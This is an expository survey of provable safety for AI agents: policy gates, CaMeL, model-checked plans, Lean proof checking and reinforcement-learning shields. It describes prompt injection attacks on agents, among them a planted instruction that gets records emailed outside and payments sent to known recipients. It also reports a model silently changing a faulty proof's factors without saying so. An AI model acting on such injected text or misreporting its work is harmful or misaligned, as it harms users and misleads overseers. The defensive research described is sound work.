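Most companies have their rules in ordinary prose, which has to be turned into conditions that a program can check. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model to translate a policy, sentence by sentence, into rules for tool calls. Each rule combines a list of tools with a condition from a fixed set that programmers have already written. A gate then applies the rules to every call without using a language model. It takes its facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so the agent cannot get a call through by claiming that the user has approved it.

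The model makes translation mistakes that a person would notice at once. One policy required the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication. NOMOS therefore checks each rule before using it and, in this case, exempts those two tools. In a test without such checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work.

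The checks find rules that cannot work, but they can miss rules that mean something different from the policy. For example, "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" became a rule that also blocked cabin upgrades, even though another clause allows them. The gate therefore guarantees compliance with the compiled rules, but not necessarily with the policy.

The rules can make an agent more successful. Yu and colleagues tested Gemma 4, an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters, as a customer-service agent for an airline and a retailer. On the airline tasks, the rules reduced the share of database changes that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6%. The share of tasks completed rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, which could be chance, but the probability of completing the same task in all three attempts rose from 23% to 37%, which probably isn't. A forbidden cancellation would have made the agent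 fail the task anyway, and refusing it gave the agent a chance to do something else. On the retail tasks, violations fell from 30.8% to 6.9%, with no significant change in task success.

### One rule, four environments

The loss of capability was much larger in some of the tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as a web page or a bill. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attackers' goals across four simulated environments. Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy for each environment, compiled it and tested the same Gemma model with and without the gate.

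| Environment | Successful attacks, no gate | Successful attacks, gate | Normal tasks done, no gate | Normal tasks done, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Workspace | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

The losses in banking and travel are small enough to be due to chance. The 3.6% in travel represents five successful attacks, four of which only required the agent to recommend a hotel in its answer, so there was no tool call for the gate to block. The attack results may somewhat overstate the gate's effectiveness, since the researchers wrote the policies knowing what the attackers would try.

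The large loss on Slack, a workplace messaging service, came largely from repairing one rule. The first version was meant to refuse a call if its recipient was unknown. However, the language model had attached this condition to the tools for inviting people and posting in channels, which have no argument named "recipient", so the condition was never true and the rule never blocked anything. With this version, 15 of 105 attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 57.1% of its normal tasks.

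An automatic check detected the mismatch and substituted a broader condition, which refuses any tool call whose target, such as a person or channel, the user has not named. No attack succeeded after that, but the agent completed only 14.3% of its normal tasks. People on Slack often want an assistant to act on things it reads, for example to summarize an article that a colleague has posted and send the summary to the team. An attacker also wants the agent to act on something it has read, and a rule that checks only whether the user named the target cannot distinguish such an attack from a legitimate request.

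The rules reduce performance less on banking tasks because users mostly pay people they have named or paid before, and the banking rule allows both. In the workspace environment, the gate would block Alice's email to Carol because `send_email` has the same broad condition as the Slack tools, and Alice said "my manager" without giving an address. The gate would allow the identical call if Alice had typed the address herself.

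A rule written for each request can be both less secure and less useful. Yu and colleagues also ran Progent, in which a language model generates a new policy from each user request. On the same banking tasks, 5.6% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 62.5% of its normal tasks. Most of the successful attacks exploited two bill-payment requests that did not specify the recipient, so the generated policy had no basis for restricting who could be paid.

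### Where each value came from

A more precise check would let the assistant use an address it has looked up if the address came from a trustworthy source. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this by splitting the assistant into two language models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software.

1. The first model, the planner, sees Alice's request and descriptions of the tools, and nothing else. It writes a short program that carries out the request.
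2. The interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls in it.
3. When the program needs something from free text, such as an address in an old message, the interpreter hands the text to the second model, the quarantined reader. This model cannot call tools. It returns a value, which the interpreter stores without showing it to the planner.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people allowed to read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
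5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy that allows or refuses the call on the basis of these labels.

For Alice, the planner writes a program that looks up her manager in the directory, finds the report and emails it. Suppose the report contains a hidden line telling the assistant to send a copy to a stranger. The planner wrote the program without seeing the report, and the interpreter makes only the calls in the program, so the hidden line cannot add a call, however persuasive it is. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted text may still determine which branch the program takes, but only among the branches the planner wrote.

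The labels deal with attacks that change the program's data but not the program itself. If Carol isn't in the directory, the reader may have to find her address in old messages, and an attacker who wrote one of those messages could make the reader return a different address. The label records that the address came from an outsider's message, so a policy can block its use. A policy can also block sending the report if Carol isn't among the people allowed to read it.

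The two-state automaton for secret files used one label for the whole assistant, so opening the salary file blocked every later message. If each value has its own label, the assistant can open the salary file and still tell Bob it is running late, as long as the message doesn't depend on the file.

On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks in its main configuration, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Yu and colleagues quote these figures and add that the loss ranged from 3 to 32 points across six model configurations. One reason for the loss is that the planner must write code to handle results it has not seen, so it needs exact descriptions of what every tool returns. The planner also has little information to plan from when the steps are in the untrusted text, as when a user says, "Do what Carol's email asks."

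### Several agents

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when agents give each other instructions, even if each agent keeps to its own plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. One agent read the applicants' records from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the records to an outside address. A coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planner treated the whole request as trusted, including the planted instruction, and added the email to its program.

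Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels. The interpreter forbids any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving planner never sees the data. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks on five models succeeded on average 12.9% of the time with no defense, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0% with multi-CaMeL.

On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, using CaMeL on each agent reduced task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. The stronger models therefore lost less, which is some evidence against a ceiling on capability. This evidence is limited because it comes from five models and the trend was not perfectly regular. Peters-Gill and colleagues also switched off the policies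 on data, which can themselves reduce task success.

### Checking the whole plan

Since the planner writes its program in advance, software can check the program before any tool runs. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) converts the program into a finite-state machine and uses a model checker to test every path through the machine against a set of rules. In the paper's example, the program reads the messages in a channel, has the quarantined reader extract Bob's address, and sends him "Meeting at 3pm". One rule requires a message's recipient to come from a trusted source, so the checker rejects the program before the first tool call. It then shows the planner the path that breaks the rule, so that the planner can try again.

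This also lets the checker verify some liveness properties, which a monitor that follows a program action by action cannot enforce. For example, a company can require an agent to resolve or escalate every security ticket it opens. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the checker handles only programs in a restricted language without open-ended loops. It also treats every loop as if it could run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a program that would have been safe. The checker proves that every path includes the call that resolves or escalates the ticket, but it doesn't prove that the call will work.

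Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL and CaMeLoT on AgentDojo's 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. CaMeL completed 49 tasks and CaMeLoT completed 51. With each system, the policies allowed the model's program in another 22 tasks, but the program didn't do what the user wanted. The policies blocked the remaining 26 tasks with CaMeL and 24 with CaMeLoT. The researchers had switched off almost all repairs for this test, so CaMeLoT might recover some of the blocked tasks in normal use.

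### Asking the user

A system that refuses a tool call can ask the user to approve it. Critics object that strict rules then leave users with work the agent was supposed to do for them. In one of Yu and colleagues' airline conversations, a customer confirmed a booking, but the first attempt failed because of a data-format error. The gate accepts each confirmation for only one attempt, so it blocked the retry, and the agent transferred the customer to a human.

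Frequent approval requests may also weaken the protection. If users can override a rule, the system guarantees only that the agent won't break it without a user's approval, which protects little if users approve everything. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes users as caught between approval fatigue and agents that act without control. It also cites evidence that users had explicitly approved most of the actions in which agents overstepped their task. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that when approvals become a formality, the agent is more autonomous in practice than its settings indicate. It recommends inserting harmless but wrong proposals to test whether reviewers notice them.

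More precise rules can avoid many of the requests for approval. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) counts these requests on AgentDojo. A basic agent asks before every call that has consequences, while FIDES, which tracks data labels much as CaMeL does, asks only when a call fails a policy check. The basic agent made up to 2.9 times as many requests as PRUDENTIA, which builds on FIDES. With the model o4-mini, PRUDENTIA made about half as many requests as FIDES (19 versus 37) and completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% versus 75.7%). These counts don't show whether people would consider the remaining requests more carefully.

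Precise permission rules can also be simple. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computations, agents may edit files in the user's project without asking. They must ask before submitting a computation, and before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because a file there might control the agent's own permissions.

### What existing agents check

Many agents that people already use lack even basic checks. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agents call a language model and act on its reply. For each place, one AI agent, without seeing the code, worked out what the program should check, and another listed what the code does check. Human reviewers verified the results. In 82% of the places, the program checked something both before and after the call. Yet 63% of the expected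 requirements were unmet, and only 5.3% of the places met every requirement.

The coding agent CodeWhale runs part of a model's reply as a Python program whenever the reply contains a certain marker. It checks that there is code to run but not that anyone has approved it. Many other requirements appear only in the prompt, so the model might ignore them.

Weng and colleagues identified 60 ways in which the missing checks might let an attacker cause harm, and made 38 of them work. Small code changes that enforced the missing requirements stopped all 38, so the immediate obstacle for agents like these is that nobody has written the rules.

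### What a permitted call leaves unsettled

A call can satisfy every rule and still be part of an attack. In 8 of the 288 banking attacks on the Gemma agent, the gate stopped every payment to the attacker, but the agent sent money to someone the user had paid before. With a second model, Llama 3.3, this happened in 11 of 140 attacks. Those payments totaled $41,250, including $40,000 sent in four installments during a task in which the user had only asked a question. The policy allows payments to known recipients, and the compiled rules didn't check whether the user had requested the payment.

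In one of the travel attacks, the Llama agent emailed the user's passport and credit card numbers to an address the user had given in the request. The policy allowed this because it forbade sending such details only to addresses the user had not given.

Tracking the origin of data has a similar limit. CaMeL can ensure that a summary goes only to Carol, but if the quarantined reader summarized a document containing false figures, Carol receives false figures. The checks also don't cover what she does after reading the summary. The assistant may also have attached the wrong file. If Alice has two files called "report" and Carol is allowed to read both, either one can pass every check, and Alice didn't specify which she meant.

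## Answers with machine-checked proofs

Some questions, including many in mathematics, are precise enough for a program to check whether an answer is correct, and not only whether a rule permits it. One language model, or thousands of them, can search for a proof by any method, and a small checker then accepts the result only if every step is valid. In 2026, this arrangement produced some of the strongest work that AI has done, which suggests that guarantees and intelligence are compatible.

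### How Lean checks a proof

A proof assistant is a program for writing proofs that a computer can check. Examples include Coq, which checked the busy beaver proof, and Lean, which most of the AI-written proofs described here use.

Lean turns proof checking into type checking. In TypeScript, a variable such as `age` has the type `number`. In Lean, a mathematical statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. Lean's kernel, the part that users have to trust, works out the type of the expression and accepts the proof if that type matches the statement.

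The doubling program, which always prints an even number, gives a short example. The statement is that for every natural number *n* there is a *k* such that *n* + *n* = *k* + *k*. The complete Lean proof is `fun n => ⟨n, rfl⟩`, a function that takes any *n* and returns two things: a value for *k*, here *n* itself, and `rfl`, Lean's name for the proof that something equals itself. The kernel checks it in four steps:

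1. It treats *n* as an arbitrary natural number.
2. It confirms that the value offered for *k* is a natural number.
3. It substitutes that value into the equation, which gives *n* + *n* = *n* + *n*.
4. It compares the two sides. They match, so `rfl` proves the equation and the kernel accepts.

With *n* + 1 as the value for *k*, the two sides would differ at step 4 and the kernel would reject the proof.

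A harder theorem needs more steps like these but no new kinds of step, so the kernel can stay small however large the search becomes. The software that produces the expression doesn't need to be trusted. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), describes even Lean's own elaborator, which expands what people type into full expressions, as "untrusted by design". The same applies to a language model that writes proofs. But the people running the check must set the theorem statement themselves and reject any proof that adds its own axioms or contains `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

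Checking is also fast. One kernel checks all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). But Anthropic's recent formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has over 13 million lines, and another recent project has over 50 million. De Moura warns that the current way of running independent kernels does not scale to that size.

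### Bugs in the kernel

The guarantee fails if the kernel is unsound. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which Lean accepted. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. The disproof exploited the kernel's failure to check the type of one argument, and the same trick could prove any statement. Lean's developers had a fix ready one hour after receiving the bug report. An independent checker called nanoda also accepted the disproof, because Kumar ran a week-old version of it that had a different bug.

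Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, concluded that independent checkers are not worth the effort. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He prefers an older design by Robin Milner, in which the programming language prevents any code outside the kernel from creating a theorem, so the system does not have to store proofs for rechecking. Two days later, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used a cybersecurity AI to find further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that the independent checker nanoda had caught all of them.

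Lean's developers have since verified a checker. Claude wrote a new kernel, con-leche, under Joachim Breitner's supervision, and proved that everything it accepts has a model in set theory, so it can never accept a contradiction. The official kernel checked this proof, which assumes that set theory is consistent. Compiler bugs could still cause errors, so Breitner also had AI translate the kernel into another language, Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm.

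Stronger models are better at finding loopholes as well as proofs, so these precautions matter more as models improve. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

### Programs that carry proofs

In 1997 the computer scientist George Necula applied the same division of labor to software in a method called proof-carrying code. For example, a company might want to run a stranger's program inside its operating system, but only if the program never reads memory outside its own area.

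1. The company publishes the rule.
2. The stranger sends the program together with a proof that it obeys the rule.
3. The company's software goes through the program and derives a logical statement that, if true, means the program obeys. If an instruction reads item *i* of a ten-item list, for example, the statement includes the claim that *i* is always between 0 and 9.
4. A small checker tests whether the proof establishes exactly this statement.
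5. If it does, the company runs the program without monitoring its memory use. Otherwise it refuses the program.

The company derives the statement to be proved from the program it received, so a proof about some other program is useless. If someone alters the program in transit, either the proof no longer matches it or the altered program is still safe.

Writing proofs used to take too much work for most software. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, recalls that the developers of seL4, a verified operating-system core, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and implementation. He expects language models to take over proof writing, since any valid proof is acceptable once the statement to be proved is right.

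### What AI has proved

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that their solutions can "blow up", reaching infinite speed, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The proof comes with Lean code that establishes the theorem.

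*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) lists three more results from November, all AI-assisted and all with Lean proofs. Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster proved that Navier–Stokes solutions can blow up with no outside force. They and Matei Coiculescu proved the same for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Alpöge also used an internal AI model to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which includes the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers. That last proof is enormous and exists only in Lean. Tao expects people will need some time to extract its strategy, so a checked proof can establish that a theorem is true before anyone can explain why.

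OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts on 6 October allows a rough comparison between checked and unchecked work. About 45% of them came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes how OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error. None of the three had Lean code.

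This is what we would expect from the guarantee, but it is weak evidence. All three withdrawals came from a single error, because two of the papers depended on a construction in the third. More than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so an error placed at random would probably have been in one of those anyway.

A paper can come with Lean code that doesn't check its main result. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code in the release, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper.

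A machine-checked theorem also doesn't guarantee that the written argument beside it is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is negative at *x* = 0. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result.

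The same researchers found mismatches between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One lemma in the paper controls a function's derivatives using four additional derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean result needs five. The researchers don't claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code proves the theorem. But the code doesn't guarantee the paper's version of the lemma for a reader who wants to reuse it.

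### Software with proofs

Models do much worse when they have to prove their programs correct than when they only have to write them. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi et al., 2026) tested ten models on 1,006 programming-contest problems. A full solution consists of a Rust program, a formal specification, and a proof that the program meets the specification. A tool called Verus checks the proof. GPT-5.5 had the best results.

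| Task | GPT-5.5's success rate |
|---|---|
| Write the program | 97.51% |
| Write the specification | 57.16% |
| Write the proof | 13.82% |
| Write all three | 6.76% |

If GPT-5.5 could release only fully verified solutions, it would answer about one problem for every 14 it can solve by ordinary coding. Every problem in the set has a reference solution that Verus accepts, so a verified answer was possible for the rest, but the model failed to find one.

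More searching improves scores. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) built a system of seven agents that repairs a proof each time the checker rejects it. With Claude Opus 4.7, the system scored 7.79% on the LeetCode problems in the same benchmark, compared with 1.88% for the model alone in a single attempt. GPT-5.5 had scored 5.51% on those problems. The task also becomes much easier when the model is given most of the solution. In *AxDafny* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro verified 92.7% of 782 programs that lacked only the hints a checker needs to complete the proof.

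These models are older than the ones that produced the autumn's mathematical results, so the current gap is probably smaller. But better proof search closes only part of it. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) tested Claude Code, an agent running Opus 4.6, on 161 tasks in Lean. The agent obtained certificates for up to 148 of them, but only 56 solutions passed an audit that also covered the specifications.

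### Proving the wrong statement

A checker guarantees that the formal statement has been proved, but the statement may not express what its writer meant. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of numbers and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the proof is trivial because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order. The table adds conditions one at a time to exclude useless programs, and each row keeps the conditions above it.

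| Condition added | An output it allows for 3, 1, 2 |
|---|---|
| The output is in ascending order | An empty list |
| It is as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| Every item in it occurs in the input | 1, 1, 1 |
| Every item occurs as often as in the input | 1, 2, 3 |

The last specification allows only one output for each input, so any program that provably meets it sorts correctly. It still permits a program that takes a thousand years to finish, because it sets no limit on running time.

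Real specifications have the same flaw. Xie and colleagues tested their specifications on wrong answers and found that 60 accepted at least one, even after human experts had reviewed them. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a list, or −1 if the number is absent. Its specification accepted −9 and −8 as an answer.

In a more extreme example, Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an earlier system in which a model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. On HumanEval, a set of 164 simple programming tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. But the system's instructions never asked for a condition on the result, and 94.7% of the accepted programs included none. For those programs, the checker established little more than that they were well formed and would finish, so 99.1% is not the share of programs proved correct.

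Their own system requires every program to refer to a separate specification. Even so, 11.48% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.82% on another. Incomplete specifications probably caused many of these failures, but faults in the tests or in the translation to Rust could explain some.

A misstatement can also be safe if it makes the theorem impossible to prove. Xena shows a plausible Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and no sound kernel will accept a proof of it. The writer discovers the mistake when every attempt at a proof fails. The writer gets no such warning when a statement is too weak, because it is easier to prove than the intended one.

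Somebody therefore has to read the statement and every definition it relies on. This is usually far less work than reading the proof, but it can still be a lot. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. These include the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of those carefully.

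### Is mathematics too narrow?

Only the checker is specialized, which answers an objection that a defender of the recurring argument could raise, that mathematics, like chess, is too narrow a domain for success there to tell us much about general intelligence. The model that searches for a proof may run any program, pursue a false analogy or change its method halfway through without affecting the guarantee. It can also be a general-purpose model. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes a general-purpose AI, with no special training in theorem proving, that converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input. Claude, which wrote con-leche and its proof, is also a general-purpose model.

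However, the objection is right about the outputs. People can state precise questions about programs, circuits and ciphers as theorems, not just questions in pure mathematics. But no theorem settles whether Alice's email sounds rude or which of her two reports she meant, and harm in the world is even harder to specify.

### What the system has to refuse

A system that releases only proved answers withholds some true ones, even when the questions are precise. A few of those answers can't be proved from the axioms in use, which is one of the limits on any system that is never wrong. Far more often, a proof exists but nobody has found it or written it in a form the checker accepts.

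A rule of publishing a paper only if its main result had a Lean proof would have held back roughly 60% of OpenAI's release. About 45% of the manuscripts had Lean code, and in about 87% of the cases that Xena counted, the code at least stated the main theorem. The rule would have stopped the three withdrawn papers, along with hundreds in which nobody has reported an error. Some papers would only have been delayed, since OpenAI seems, according to Xena, to have published before finishing some of the formal proofs.

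The tools also exclude some questions. Verus supports only part of Rust, so Xie and colleagues left out problems that need decimal arithmetic or certain common data structures. They also discarded problems that neither their agent nor a human expert could verify within a time limit. The benchmark's success rates therefore apply only to problems selected because they could be verified.

Designers can avoid most of this loss by guaranteeing a label instead of the whole output. An assistant can answer any question, provided that the software around it adds the word "proved" only when the kernel has accepted a proof, and shows the user the exact statement that was proved. Users still get the unproved answers and can decide how far to trust them.

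## Shields in reinforcement learning

A "proved" label helps people who read an answer before they use it, but an agent's action takes effect as soon as the agent takes it. Designers can instead give the agent a shield, a component that forbids or replaces unsafe actions. Control engineers usually call it a safety filter. Researchers have proved that a good enough filter does not reduce an agent's long-run performance, although the result depends on what the agent is compared with.

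Most work on shields concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. The standard mathematical description is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. The agent doesn't know the probabilities at the start, so without a shield it has to take dangerous actions, such as stepping off a cliff, to learn that they are dangerous.

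### Building a shield

The two-state monitor for secret files can wait until the assistant tries to send a message, because nothing leaves the system without passing the monitor. A physical environment, however, changes by itself. A car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge, when it hasn't yet broken any rule. A shield must therefore identify the states that make a later violation unavoidable, which requires a world model, a description of how the environment can respond to each action.

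In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) showed how to compute such a shield. One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 liters. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to learn which schedule uses the least energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear. The designers know only that an open valve lets in between 1 and 2 liters a second and that the outflow is between 0 and 1 liter a second.

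1. The designers write the rule as an automaton. It records how recently the valve switched, and it enters an error state if the tank overflows, runs dry or the valve switches too early.
2. They write the world model as a second automaton, which allows every change in the water level that the flow limits permit. It needs no probabilities.
3. Software combines the two, so that each combined state pairs a state of the rule with a state of the model. The tank has 602 combined states.
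4. The software marks the error states as lost. It then marks any state in which every action could lead to a lost state, and repeats this until it finds no more. From the states that remain, called the winning region, the agent can obey the rule forever, whatever the environment does within the limits of the model.
5. While the agent runs, the shield allows an action only if every outcome that the model permits is in the winning region.

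Suppose the level is 98 liters and the valve has to stay open for one more second. Two liters may flow in and none out, which would bring the level to 100, so this state is lost. A level of 96 with two seconds to go is lost for the same reason. Opening the valve at 94 could lead to that state one second later, so the shield forbids it. At 93, the shield allows the agent to open the valve because the level can reach at most 99 before the agent may close it.

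An agent that starts in the winning region always has at least one allowed action, and no allowed action can take it outside that region. The proof therefore holds for any agent, however it learns. Alshiekh and colleagues also proved that their shield is as permissive as the guarantee allows. If the shield blocks an action, then in some environment that fits the model, taking that action could lead to a violation no matter what the agent did next.

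The shield can either remove unsafe actions before the agent chooses or replace an unsafe choice afterward. Replacement works even with an agent that has finished learning and doesn't know about the shield, but a poor replacement can reduce the agent's reward. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, note that shields commonly pick a random safe action or a fixed fallback. Their shield simulates a few steps ahead and favors safe actions with better predicted outcomes. In simple grid worlds, even a short look ahead could be enough to find the best path.

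### Control barrier functions

The tank's automaton has a finite number of states, but the position and speed of a real machine vary continuously. For such systems engineers often use control barrier functions, which Aaron Ames and colleagues helped to develop. Let *x* be the state and *u* the control, and suppose that the state changes at the rate *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*. The designer chooses a function *h* that is zero or positive exactly on a set of safe states. It is a control barrier function if, at every state in that set, some available control satisfies

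∇*h*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*) ≥ −α*h*(*x*)

where α is a positive constant. (The general version replaces α*h* with an increasing function of *h*.) The left side is the rate at which *h* changes. The inequality lets *h* fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. If the control always satisfies it, *h* after *t* seconds is at least its starting value times e^(−α*t*), so a system that starts in the safe set never leaves it.

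For the tank, *h* can be the remaining space, 100 − *x*. The inequality then limits the net inflow to α(100 − *x*). If α is 0.1 per second, the tank may gain at most 2 liters a second at a level of 80, 1 liter at 90 and 0.1 at 99. This requires a valve that can open partway and adjust at any moment. The filter passes the agent's choice if it satisfies the inequality and otherwise substitutes the nearest choice that does. If the agent chooses an inflow of 2 liters a second at a level of 90, with no outflow, the filter reduces it to 1 liter a second.

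This filter intervenes earlier than it has to. If the valve can shut instantly, filling the tank at full speed to 99 liters does no harm. A larger α delays the intervention, but a real valve takes time to close, so designers can't raise α without limit.

### A theorem about permissive filters

Many researchers have assumed that filters of this kind hold an agent back. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, proved that they need not. The paper considers environments with failure states that the agent must avoid with certainty. Call a state secure if some policy can avoid failure forever from there, and call an action safe if it can only lead to secure states. A perfect filter then meets two conditions:

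- Whatever the agent proposes, the filter's output is a safe action.
- If the proposal is already safe, the filter leaves it unchanged.

Oh and colleagues treat the filter as part of the environment. The agent can propose any action, the filter corrects the proposal, and the agent learns from the result. They prove that the agent never fails during training, and that a learning algorithm which converges in ordinary environments also converges in the filtered environment. They also prove that if the agent's policy comes within ε of the best return possible in the filtered environment, then the same policy, run through the same filter, comes within ε of the best return that any safe policy can achieve.

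The proof of the third part rests on the equation that defines the best achievable return V from a state *s*:

V(*s*) = max over actions *a* of [*r*(*s*, *a*) + γ × the expected V of the next state]

Here *r* is the immediate reward and γ, a number below 1, discounts the future. The maximum is over the safe actions for the best safe policy, and over every action the filter can output for the filtered environment. These sets are the same because the filter outputs only safe actions and the agent can get any safe action by proposing it. The two equations are therefore identical, and discounting ensures that they have only one solution.

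The theorem assumes that every episode starts in a secure state, that the rewards are bounded, and that neither the rewards nor the environment's probabilities change over time. The most demanding assumption is that the designers have a perfect filter. Some filters, such as a control barrier filter that starts slowing the inflow at 80 liters, also block some safe actions. With such a filter, the same reasoning shows only that the agent can approach the best policy the filter allows, which may be much worse than the best safe policy.

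The experiments used a simulated car with two tasks, driving to a goal between pillars and circling quickly inside a square wall. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by an attempt to stop, and rejected the action if the car couldn't come to rest safely within 100 steps. Agents with this filter had no violations in either task over five training runs. A second filter relied on a neural network's estimate of which states were safe. Agents with that filter had some violations, but fewer than unfiltered agents. Agents trained with either filter matched or exceeded the final return of the unfiltered agents.

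These results support the theorem but provide little evidence of how much reward is lost by making an agent safe. A crash ended the episode for the standard unfiltered agent and cut off all further reward, so that agent also had a reason to avoid crashes. The experiments don't show how much reward an agent with no reason to avoid crashes could have earned.

### The price of the rule

The theorem compares the filtered agent with the best *safe* policy, and an unsafe policy may get more reward. Suppose that an agent receives 20 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point for each step, with no discounting. A short route takes five steps, but on the third step the agent has a 10% chance of a fall that ends the episode. A longer route takes nine steps and is safe.

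On the short route, the agent earns 20 − 5 = 15 with a probability of 0.9 and loses 3 with a probability of 0.1, so its expected return is 13.5 − 0.3 = 13.2. On the long route, it earns 20 − 9 = 11. A perfect filter blocks the short route, so the agent learns to take the long one. This is the best return any safe agent can get, consistent with the theorem, but it is 2.2 lower than the expected return on the short route. A more intelligent agent can't recover this difference, because the limit comes from the rule and the map.

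Whether the 2.2 is a real loss depends on the rewards. Under the current rewards, a fall is no worse than a wasted trip. If a fall also carried a penalty of more than 22, the short route would be worth less than 11 and the agent would have no reason to take it. People who insist on a shield presumably think a fall is at least that bad, in which case the shield takes away nothing they value.

An error in the shield's model can reduce the agent's reward far more than the rule itself does. If the model wrongly marks both routes as unsafe, the agent stays where it is and earns 0. The shield is still sound, since nobody ever falls, but the theorem doesn't apply because the shield blocks a safe route.

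Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested a similar choice. In their "crossroads" environment, an agent chooses between a safe road and a risky one with a higher reward, then follows it for 100 steps. With a shield that looked 100 steps ahead, the agent took the safe road, received a reward of 5.12 and never entered an unsafe state. With shields that looked 75 or fewer steps ahead, it took the risky road and received 9.57, but 40.1% of its trips were unsafe. The guarantee nearly halved the reward, and shields that didn't look far enough ahead gave no protection.

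### Allowing a small risk

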